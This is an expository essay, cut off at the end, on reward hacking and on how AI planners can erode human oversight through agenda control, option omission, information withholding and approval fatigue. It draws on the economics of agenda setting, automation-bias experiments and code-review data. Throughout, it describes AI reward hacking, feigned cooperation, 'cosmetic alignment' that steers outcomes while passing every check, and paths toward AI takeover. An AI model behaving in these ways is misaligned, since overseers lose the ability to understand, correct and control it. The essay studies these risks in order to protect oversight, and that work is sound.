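OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat that went round in circles instead of racing in the game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the course quickly, but DeepMind (2020) explains that they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track. Points for intermediate steps make learning easier, because a beginner may never reach the finish line by chance. Here they changed which behaviour scored best, and the boat learned to hit the same blocks over and over. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but James Meigs of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports that it outscored human players by 20 percent.

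Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the mistake. It is harder to say in advance how close a stated goal must be to the real one before a machine can safely maximise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached this by comparing two reward functions. The true one scores what people care about, and the proxy is the one the system receives. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

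*J*(true, π) < *J*(true, π′) and *J*(proxy, π) > *J*(proxy, π′)

where *J* is the expected total reward. A switch from π′ to π then looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, in any combination:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Points the robot gets | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
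| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

People can safely leave things out of this robot's goal if those things together matter no more than any single thing they included. But a small change in what the kitchen is worth makes a safe goal unsafe, even though the robot is given the same points.

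### A theorem about simplified goals

The robot has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from, but Skalse and colleagues' main theorem concerns systems with more freedom. It applies if the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the system can start from some policy, slightly change its probabilities of taking each action in any direction, and still have an available policy. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. So no useful simplification of the true goal is completely safe. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't help, because those policies also include an open set.

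The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that don't depend on earlier history. It holds because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, there is always some small change in those frequencies that raises one sum and lowers the other.

In the road planner example, suppose residents would accept two minutes of extra travel per trip to prevent one death a year, but the council has set *w* to 1. A change that shortens every trip by 1.5 minutes and causes one more death a year raises the planner's score by 0.5, but by the residents' weighting it makes the city worse off by 0.5. Even if the residents' weight were 1.01, a change that shortened every trip by 1.005 minutes and caused one more death a year would raise the planner's score while making the city worse off.

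The same error did no harm when plans A and B were the only options, because every weight above 2/3 favours plan B. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward function, still scores some policies differently, and cannot be hacked. An imprecise goal is therefore safer with a planner that offers two roads than with one that can adjust every kerb in the city. The same formula may control planners less well as they become more capable.

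The theorem does not show how large the harm would be. With a true weight of 1.01, residents lose only 0.005 points from the bad trade, but it still counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some minimum size. Their definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be very good in reality, though a system is unlikely to find such behaviour. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

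A hackable goal may also never lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers built flawed reward functions for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose at first, then collapsed while the flawed reward kept rising. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that avoiding it has become harder.

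They advise treating a learned reward function as a way to produce a policy in a safe setting, and checking the policy before using it. A council that followed this advice would have to examine the plans as well as set *w*.

### Newer attempts to write safer goals

Later research uses a less demanding standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that reward functions for complex tasks, such as driving a car, are nearly always wrong in some respect. It compares the system with a reference policy, which could be the way people do the job now. The proxy reward must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy gives people less of what they care about than the reference policy would.

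*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that the reward functions its method repairs cannot be hacked in this sense. For the city, this guarantee would mean that the new roads are at least as good as those the engineers used to build, though they might still be much worse than the best roads the planner could design.

Reward functions also cause problems when they can score only what people see. *Reward Function Design*, a primer for AI researchers, points out that a learning system cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. It predicts that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate. The same ambiguity affects any score that depends on inspection, as in Christiano's example of police who suppress complaints.

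The primer also distinguishes a bad reward function from a good one that the system learns badly. The planning systems it discusses judge new plans by a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. People show the same gap between estimated and actual reward when they refuse an addictive drug that they would find rewarding if they took it. The refusal is good for the person, but a programmer would find it hard to predict what such an agent would do, even after writing its reward function.

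A council might try to protect its own power by writing it into the goal, but the wording would matter a great deal. A planner told to ensure that people end up in control could take control for fifty years and then hand it back. The primer suggests scoring the whole course of a plan, including how well it fits the idea that people remain in control throughout, and combining this with a score for the result. The council would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

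### How little an approval says

An approval tells the planner much less than a goal does. Information theory measures a message in bits, where one bit is enough to tell apart two equally likely possibilities. If the council approves a plan with probability *p*, its decision carries on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This is at most 1, when approval and refusal are equally likely. If the council approves 95 percent of plans, the figure is about 0.29. A thousand such decisions carry about 286 bits, which is roughly what a computer uses to store 36 letters of text.

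When the councillors say yes 95 percent of the time, a no carries 4.3 bits of information, compared with 0.07 for a yes. But the planner still can't tell from a no alone whether they disliked the noise or the price.

Short answers can add up if people choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one plan from more than a million if each question splits the remaining plans in half. Twenty approve-or-reject decisions with a 95 percent approval rate carry less than 6 bits of information, enough to pick out one plan from about fifty.

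The number of bits in a message doesn't measure how much depends on it. If the planner proposes to flood an inhabited valley, the council can prevent this with a one-bit veto. Choosing between plans A and B also takes only one bit, although six lives a year depend on the choice.

### The power to write the proposal

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. A standard theory predicted that majority voting would produce the budget that the median voter, the one in the middle, likes best. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed why this prediction can fail when only one body may make proposals. Nobody has to offer voters the budget they prefer, so they can only choose between the proposal and the fallback that takes effect if they vote no.

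In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer, or agenda setter, wants the largest budget that voters will approve. The proposer knows the voters' preferences exactly, there is only one vote, and the law fixes the fallback budget that applies if voters reject the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal also consider a proposer who wants a particular budget, which is closer to the case of a machine with a goal.

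Suppose the planner proposes how much of the city's road space to give to cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, and only the council has to approve. The council wants 50 and judges any other figure by its distance from 50. If it refuses the proposal, the figure will be 20. The planner's score is highest at 90. The council likes any figure from 20 to 80 at least as much as the fallback of 20, so the planner proposes 80 and the council approves.

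The council is now 30 points from what it wanted, as far as it would have been if it had refused. If the fallback were 0, the council would accept anything, and the planner would get its 90.

| Fallback | What the council accepts | What a planner aiming for 90 proposes | Distance from the council's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
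| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |

The council votes yes in every row, so someone who knew both sides' aims would learn nothing from its vote. But with a fallback of 40, the veto still lowers the figure from 90 to 60, because much of a veto's power comes from deterring proposals that would be rejected.

A planner aiming for 50 would propose 50 whatever the fallback, and its monopoly on proposals would cost the council nothing. In this example, the council's loss is always the smaller of two distances:

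loss = min(|planner's aim − 50|, |fallback − 50|)

The council therefore loses only if the planner's aim differs from its own and the fallback is also bad. Alignment brings the planner's aim closer to the council's, and the ability to manage without the planner improves the fallback. Defenders of a world where people only choose the goals rely on the planner's aim being right, while critics point out that the fallback is getting worse.

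The formula also shows why the city might not notice the danger. Suppose the planner aims for 50, and the fallback falls from 40 to 0 over twenty years as the engineers retire. The council still gets 50 every year. If a software update then moved the planner's aim to 90, the council would get 90, instead of the 60 it would have got with the old fallback of 40.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, so a proposer who wants a large project benefits from a bad fallback. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, however, suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size should not depend on the state of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal warn that reviews which cut a programme's budget to zero unless legislators renew it could strengthen the agencies they are supposed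 to discipline. For the same reason, a city should be wary of asking a planner that aims for 90 whether the city still needs engineers.

A change in Oregon tested the theory. Until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed tax often fell back to very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let these districts keep at least the previous year's budget in dollars. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence concerns school officials in one state, but the logic doesn't depend on whether a person or an automated system writes the proposals.

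### When the planner can propose again

A council that can send back one plan after another is better off than the example suggests. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) studies a proposer who keeps making proposals until voters approve one. Voters compare each proposal with the revisions they expect to follow, so they may reject one that is better for them than the fallback. A machine can revise a plan in minutes, so a council might reasonably reject 80 and wait for 70.

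Groups are easier to exploit. In Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the proposer can adapt each new proposal to the result of the last vote. Their example translates easily to three councillors who rank four road plans:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Councillor 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Councillor 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

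The city currently has plan Z. In each of three rounds, the planner may propose a replacement for the current plan, and the replacement passes if two councillors agree. The planner ranks W highest, then X, Y and Z. It proposes Y, then X, then W, and the council approves each by majority vote. The city ends up with W, although every councillor prefers Z to W.

This can happen even if the councillors look ahead. If they refuse Y in the first round, the planner can still get X by the end, and councillors 1 and 3 prefer W to X. So those two vote for Y, knowing that it will lead to W. This happens because no majority can commit to keeping Z.

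The general result holds when, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition is almost certain to hold in the standard model when a decision has at least three dimensions, such as cost, speed and noise. The result also requires enough rounds and a fixed end to them. Earlier research found that a proposer has much less power if voters can reopen the question indefinitely, so a council has reason to be suspicious of deadlines. Ali and colleagues find that a proposer may benefit from inventing a reason to impose a deadline.

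A proposer may also control what the approver learns about the proposal. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that the proposer gains by revealing only part of the truth when the two sides expect to disagree enough.

### Options nobody sees

In Ali and colleagues' example, the councillors at least know that plans W to Z exist. An AI planner could also influence them by leaving out options, such as the plan that would have saved the old trees. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, two researchers at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, call this influence "selection power". A system has selection power if it can shape the set of possible options, decide which ones people see, or frame the reasons for each. The term can mislead because it refers to the power of the machine that prepares the list, while the person who picks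 from the list may have very little power.

The term "cosmetic alignment" describes a system that passes every check but steers outcomes away from what its overseers intended by omitting or framing options. For example, every plan a system gives a city council might meet the safety rules and come with a full explanation, while none of them spares the city's old trees. An auditor who checked each plan would find nothing wrong. The term fits slightly less well if the system left out a plan that spared the trees by mistake, but the council would still lose them.

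They propose that the AI system should no longer draw up the list of options. Instead, a program with no goal of its own produces more candidates than needed. The AI system scores them and gives reasons for and against each. A fixed procedure then removes candidates that break the rules and chooses among the rest partly by lottery. Finally, a check blocks any option that lacks arguments on both sides, and the remaining options appear in random order.

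The researchers tested this design on financial tasks with a small, fixed pool of candidates and no real people making the decisions. They did not formally prove that its safeguards always hold. The design seems best suited to choices among things that already exist, such as suppliers or investment funds. But somebody has to invent a road plan, and a program simple enough to have no goal may not invent good ones. Whoever writes that program would also gain some power over the list.

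### Who counts in a group

Machines can gain influence over a committee's decisions by taking seats on it as well as by preparing its options. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes such changes with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

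A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. An invented example shows what happens if a city gives some of the seats to machines:

| Seats held by machines | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first seat given to a machine has the largest effect, removing six of the ten coalitions that people could form without a machine. With two machines on the committee, people still hold a majority, but they can pass a decision without a machine's vote only if all three agree.

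Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, people no longer take part in the decision. If the city abolished two seats, any two of the three remaining people could decide. In AI agenda control, machines influence which alternatives people vote on.

They propose to track these changes with three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. The measures detect different changes. When machines take seats in the example, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, and only their membership changes. When the city abolishes seats, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two, and their number falls from ten to three.

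Agenda control is harder to count because people may still hold every seat. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it "practically invisible", since people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. One way to make it visible is to count whoever sets the agenda as part of each coalition. If only a planner can propose a road and three of five councillors must approve it, the smallest coalition that can get a road built is the planner and any three councillors. There are ten such coalitions, and the planner belongs to all of them, while each councillor belongs to six. Any three councillors can still block a road, but they need the planner to get one built.

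### What the model proves and what it assumes

In the terminal state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A machine that decided everything would be such a coalition, and so would a human dictator. A committee that required unanimity would also qualify, because only the whole committee could decide, even though each member would have a veto. The number of coalitions is therefore a poor guide to whether people have lost power unless one also looks at who belongs to them.

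The model's mathematical structure implies that this end state exists, but whether any society will approach it, or could return from it, depends on facts about people and machines. Boudreaux told RAND that return might be difficult because the machines would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing machines from so many decisions would be costly and complex. Aligned machines would presumably give power back when asked, but the other two difficulties would remain.

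Counting coalitions also treats power as a matter of whose agreement is necessary. This leaves out influence without a vote, such as a newspaper campaign that changes a council's decision. A machine with a vote would also reduce the number of all-human coalitions even if it always voted as the residents wished. Someone who believes that aligned machines leave people in charge could therefore accept all the figures and still deny that anyone had lost anything.

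The figures could still help people notice a trend. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making, and long-term monitoring of who belongs to decisive coalitions. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. He lists how often people override an AI recommendation as one warning sign. That number needs careful interpretation, because in the road-space example the council approves every proposal whether the planner aims for 50 or 90.

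Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Such a threshold would stop machines from deciding everything among themselves, but it would not be enough to preserve a selector's wider jobs. In all ten coalitions that can get a road built, three of the four members are people, so the city would meet even a 75 percent threshold while the planner wrote every proposal. A stricter rule could require that at least one all-human coalition be able to adopt its own plan.

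People also need to be able to produce such a plan. Boudreaux practises this on a small scale by writing down his own ideas before he asks an AI model for any, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He and Moon recommend that organisations keep the expertise needed to restore human decision-making, and test whether they could do so. Keeping its engineers would help the council even if it never used them, because having them would improve the fallback. If they raised the fallback from 0 to 40, a planner aiming for 90 would have to settle for 60.

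## Whether people can judge what they approve

A planner whose goal is 90 proposes 60 only because the council would recognise a worse plan and reject it. Real road plans are harder to judge than a number between 0 and 100. A plan may rest on hundreds of pages of traffic forecasts, and a council without engineers may have to rely on the planner's account of what the road would do.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

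*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over it. The board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

In their model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent works for her. Here the principal is the council and the agent is its planner. Several projects are possible, and at first neither side can tell them apart. The council learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the planner does so with probability *e*. A council that knows picks its own favourite. If only the planner knows, it proposes its favourite and the council accepts. If neither knows, nothing gets built. The planner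 therefore decides in a share of cases equal to

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose a council with few projects and plenty of engineers ends up with many projects and no engineers, while its planner improves:

| | *E* | *e* | Council decides | Planner decides | Nothing built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 0.1 | 0.99 | 10% | 89% | 1% |

The council has the same legal rights in both rows, and it approves every road that gets built.

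These figures assume that an uninformed council says yes. In the model this is sensible, because the planner's favourite project never leaves the council worse off than building nothing, while guessing among the others could be disastrous. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who might propose something harmful. The principal can then refuse to sign until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful projects, provided she can verify it. For example, a council that knew nothing about engineering could still insist on a load test before opening a bridge.

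Losing real authority can be a good bargain. Say the council's favourite project would bring it $10 million, and the planner's favourite would bring it $8 million on average. Leaving aside the cost of studying projects, the council in the second row can expect

0.1 × 10 + 0.891 × 8 ≈ 8.1

million dollars. If it refused everything it didn't understand, it could expect $1 million.

Christiano described on the 80,000 Hours podcast a case in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good. Or they can refuse, but then they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Approving and waiting is reasonable for the timing of a traffic light, which a city can change back the next morning. It is much riskier for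 a tunnel, or for anything whose faults take thirty years to appear.

The model also suggests why a council might stop studying plans altogether. A council that understands the projects gets $10 million instead of whatever the planner's proposal would bring. Understanding them is therefore worth

(1 − *αe*) × $10 million

where *α* is the fraction of its best outcome that the council gets from the planner's favourite. With *α* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.9, this comes to $2.8 million. With a better and more closely aligned planner, where *α* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.99, it falls to about $600,000. A council that watches its spending will then study less, and it will be right to do so as long as its estimate of *α* is correct. But it needs some understanding of the projects to make that estimate.

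In human organisations, this loss of control has a benefit. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so an overloaded boss, who overrules her staff less often, gets more initiative from them. A machine trained to search for good plans probably doesn't need that incentive, in which case the council would lose control without gaining anything.

An agent with different aims may also prefer the principal to stay ignorant. In the model, he helps her understand the projects only if her favourite would give him more than a fraction *e* of his best outcome. At *e* = 0.99, a planner would explain itself only if its aims were almost identical to the council's, which is when the council has least need to check it.

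### Accepting a wrong answer

People also accept machines' mistakes that they could have caught. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a broader habit, cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer as their own and stop reasoning about the question.

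Three experiments used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot that was secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77 points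 out of 100, compared with 65), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Relying on the chatbot wasn't foolish on average. If it is right with probability *p*, people who have access to it can expect to get

31.5 + 39.5*p*

percent of the puzzles right. This is more than 45.8 once *p* is above 0.36, so even a fairly poor chatbot would have raised their scores. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But people who defer get the machine's mistakes along with its knowledge, and a selector's veto is useful mainly when the machine is wrong.

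A 30-second time limit made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice, but money and feedback helped them reject it. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents for each correct answer, entered a lottery, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. Even so, they got only 45.5 percent right when the chatbot was wrong, and 64.2 percent right on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

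The three experiments, with a small additional online sample, covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. Its implications for a whole society are less clear. The participants worked alone for a short time and had little to gain, whereas a council has weeks to decide and usually has opponents who want to find its mistakes. On the other hand, nobody can check a traffic forecast by adding up two numbers, as anyone can with the price of a ball.

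### More code than people can review

Software companies offer better evidence about approval at work, because many of them record it. A programmer submits a proposed change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can discuss, approve or refuse before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

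The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

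For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. By the end, it was handling 310 in the same time, and about 99 had no human review. People reviewed about 211, up from 89, but the typical reviewer commented no more often than before, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments.

The quality of the code did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures do not capture undiscovered defects, service outages, or code that will be hard to maintain.

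There are at least two ways to read this. Human review may never have caught much, since reviewers were already approving half of all changes without comment before AI wrote most of the code. Or the problems may appear later, when somebody has to repair a program that no one at the company has read. The records aren't enough to tell which reading is right, because they show who approved a change but not whether that person understood it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use. And a developer can often undo a bad change to software in minutes, which is rarely possible with a law or a bridge.

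Public AI research code shows a similar trend, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", which seems to mean people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30 percent. The early figure was already low, so some of these people had less of their work reviewed than others did even before they used the tools.

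Some companies have stopped asking people to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People at such companies can still choose what the software should do and test whether it does, but they no longer approve how it works.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

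Coding agents also ask for permission while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally stopped by default to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The same post announced that an automated check would replace the requests for most subscribers.

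A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most commands are probably routine, so even someone who read every request closely might approve 97 percent. A better test is whether people stop dangerous commands. Anthropic ran such a test, according to the software blog Hyrax. The human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests.

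Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. A catch rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones. The decline over a session is more informative because it compares people with people.

Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A decision about a plan carries about 0.96 bits of information on average, by the measure used earlier for the council's approvals, compared with about 0.19 for a decision about a single command. Some rejections may only be a convenient way to ask for a small change, but people still seem to pay more attention to decisions about the direction of the work. If so, a city would do better to ask its councillors about twenty plans a year than about two thousand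 kerbs.

All this evidence comes from programmers using one company's tool. A parliament that votes on one budget a year may well be more careful than a programmer who clicks "approve" fifty times in an afternoon. But a parliament that had to approve thousands of machine-made decisions would have the same problem as the programmer.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

People also use AI systems to help them decide what to believe and do in their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

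Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into believing that the economy matters more than wildlife. Or it might write a letter to the authorities on their behalf that doesn't reflect their views.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. In some of these, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

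These rates describe potential rather than actual disempowerment, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, though different kinds of people may have begun to submit feedback. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a system on these ratings could therefore reward it for taking over people's judgement, although some users may want to hand that judgement over.

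The rarity of severe cases offers little reassurance about a world of selectors, because the definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out most losses of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation does not count as disempowered. A councillor who understood the planner's proposal, judged it by her own values and voted accordingly would not count either, even if she had no way to get any other road built. Two of the four researchers also worked for Anthropic, whose product they were studying.

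Sharma and colleagues suggest how private habits could affect a society. Teams of people and machines may outcompete people who work alone before machines replace people outright. If the people in these teams have stopped using their own judgement, more and more important work may reflect values that nobody chose.

### Whether overseeing machines wears down skill

A selector's ability to judge could also decline over time. Margaret Mitchell's proposal for "strategic friction" comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As machines take over routine work, operators practise less and follow events less closely. They become less prepared than when they did everything themselves, yet they must still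 step in when something unusual happens.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. The user has to pursue their own goal while checking a long stream of plans and actions, which the agents produce faster than anyone can read. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

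Their evidence varies in strength. It includes research on overreliance and loss of vigilance, early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and programmers' complaints that supervising an agent is dull. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who had used AI during endoscopies, which reported that relying on it repeatedly could make them worse at diagnosis without it. This is closer to what critics of the selector world fear, because the doctors were experts and had already learned the skill. But much of this evidence concerns people who have stopped doing a task, and they would lose the skill even if they oversaw nothing. An inspector who also designs a junction every month might keep the skill.

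Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make itself worse. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train their systems on them. Tired users tend to approve fluent summaries and simple plans, so the systems learn to produce more of these, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This would be reward hacking with the human overseer as the weak point. The higher ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with this account, but don't show that the whole cycle occurs.

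A city could easily try many of the proposed remedies. Like Boudreaux, councillors could write down their own ideas before they open the planner's proposal. The planner could show them several options and ask what evidence would change their minds. Engineers could regularly design roads without it. Reviewers could take breaks and swap tasks. The person who approves a plan should not benefit from its approval, and nobody should have a target for the number of approvals. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target, since it measured success by completed pull requests.

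The city could also plant errors in the planner's proposals to see whether reviewers notice them. Twenty would be enough to expose a serious problem, since a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would find about 18, while one who did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would find about 3. Reviewers would also learn quickly whether they had been right, as people did from the feedback in the third Wharton experiment. Councils seldom get such feedback from real roads, because a bad decision may take years to show.

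Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures have drawbacks. Employers could use the monitoring to judge staff, and people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that someone using a search engine judges a page it has found, whereas someone using an agent has to authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Pilots and surgeons have learned to supervise fast, complicated work, though they had years of training and many people supervising AI agents have had none.

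### Machines that help people check machines

A more ambitious reply is that people don't need to understand everything themselves if machines can help them check other machines. Defenders of the selector world rely on a similar idea when they expect honest advisers to warn people who are about to lose power.

Christiano described an early version of this reply, called iterated amplification, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A person starts by training a weak AI system whose work is easy to judge. As the system improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, so that together they remain more capable than the system they are training. If each version is aligned, it can help train the next. Christiano presented this as a hope, and added that the human's role becomes "kind of minimal" by the end of training. The method is meant to keep the systems aligned, not to give people work.

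Anthropic's test of dangerous commands provides some support, since the automated check caught more than six times as many as people did, though it missed 116. If people had then reviewed those and caught the same 13.6 percent, they would have stopped about 16 more. The company in He and colleagues' study also moved much of its reviewing to machines without a visible drop in quality.

Developers studied in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found AI review useful for both quality and speed. But those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the amount of code to review than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the tools don't work, because the developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to turn to AI for help. Some developers also worried about relying on AI review too much.

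A more serious difficulty is that people may accept a machine's verdict on a plan even when it is wrong. In the Wharton experiments, people followed a machine's wrong answers about four times out of five. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about explanations, which can be false or can settle someone's opinion before they have thought about the question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, if an automated checker raised *E* from 0.1 to 0.8, the planner would decide in 20 percent of cases instead of 89 percent. But if the councillors had to rely on the checker's verdict every time, much of the real authority that the planner lost would go to the checker.

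Whether this happens depends on what the checker gives them. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other side can verify it at no cost, and soft if it amounts to a suggestion. "This bridge is unsafe" is soft when it comes from a machine that nobody can question. "This bridge will crack under two full lorries" is nearly hard, because the city can borrow two lorries and test it. Bun's test suite did this for Sumner, who did not have to trust Claude's opinion of its own code. Machine checkers therefore add most to people's power when they offer something people can test for themselves, and least when the dispute is about a forecast for 2060 or what residents would want if they thought about it longer.

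### What European law asks of overseers

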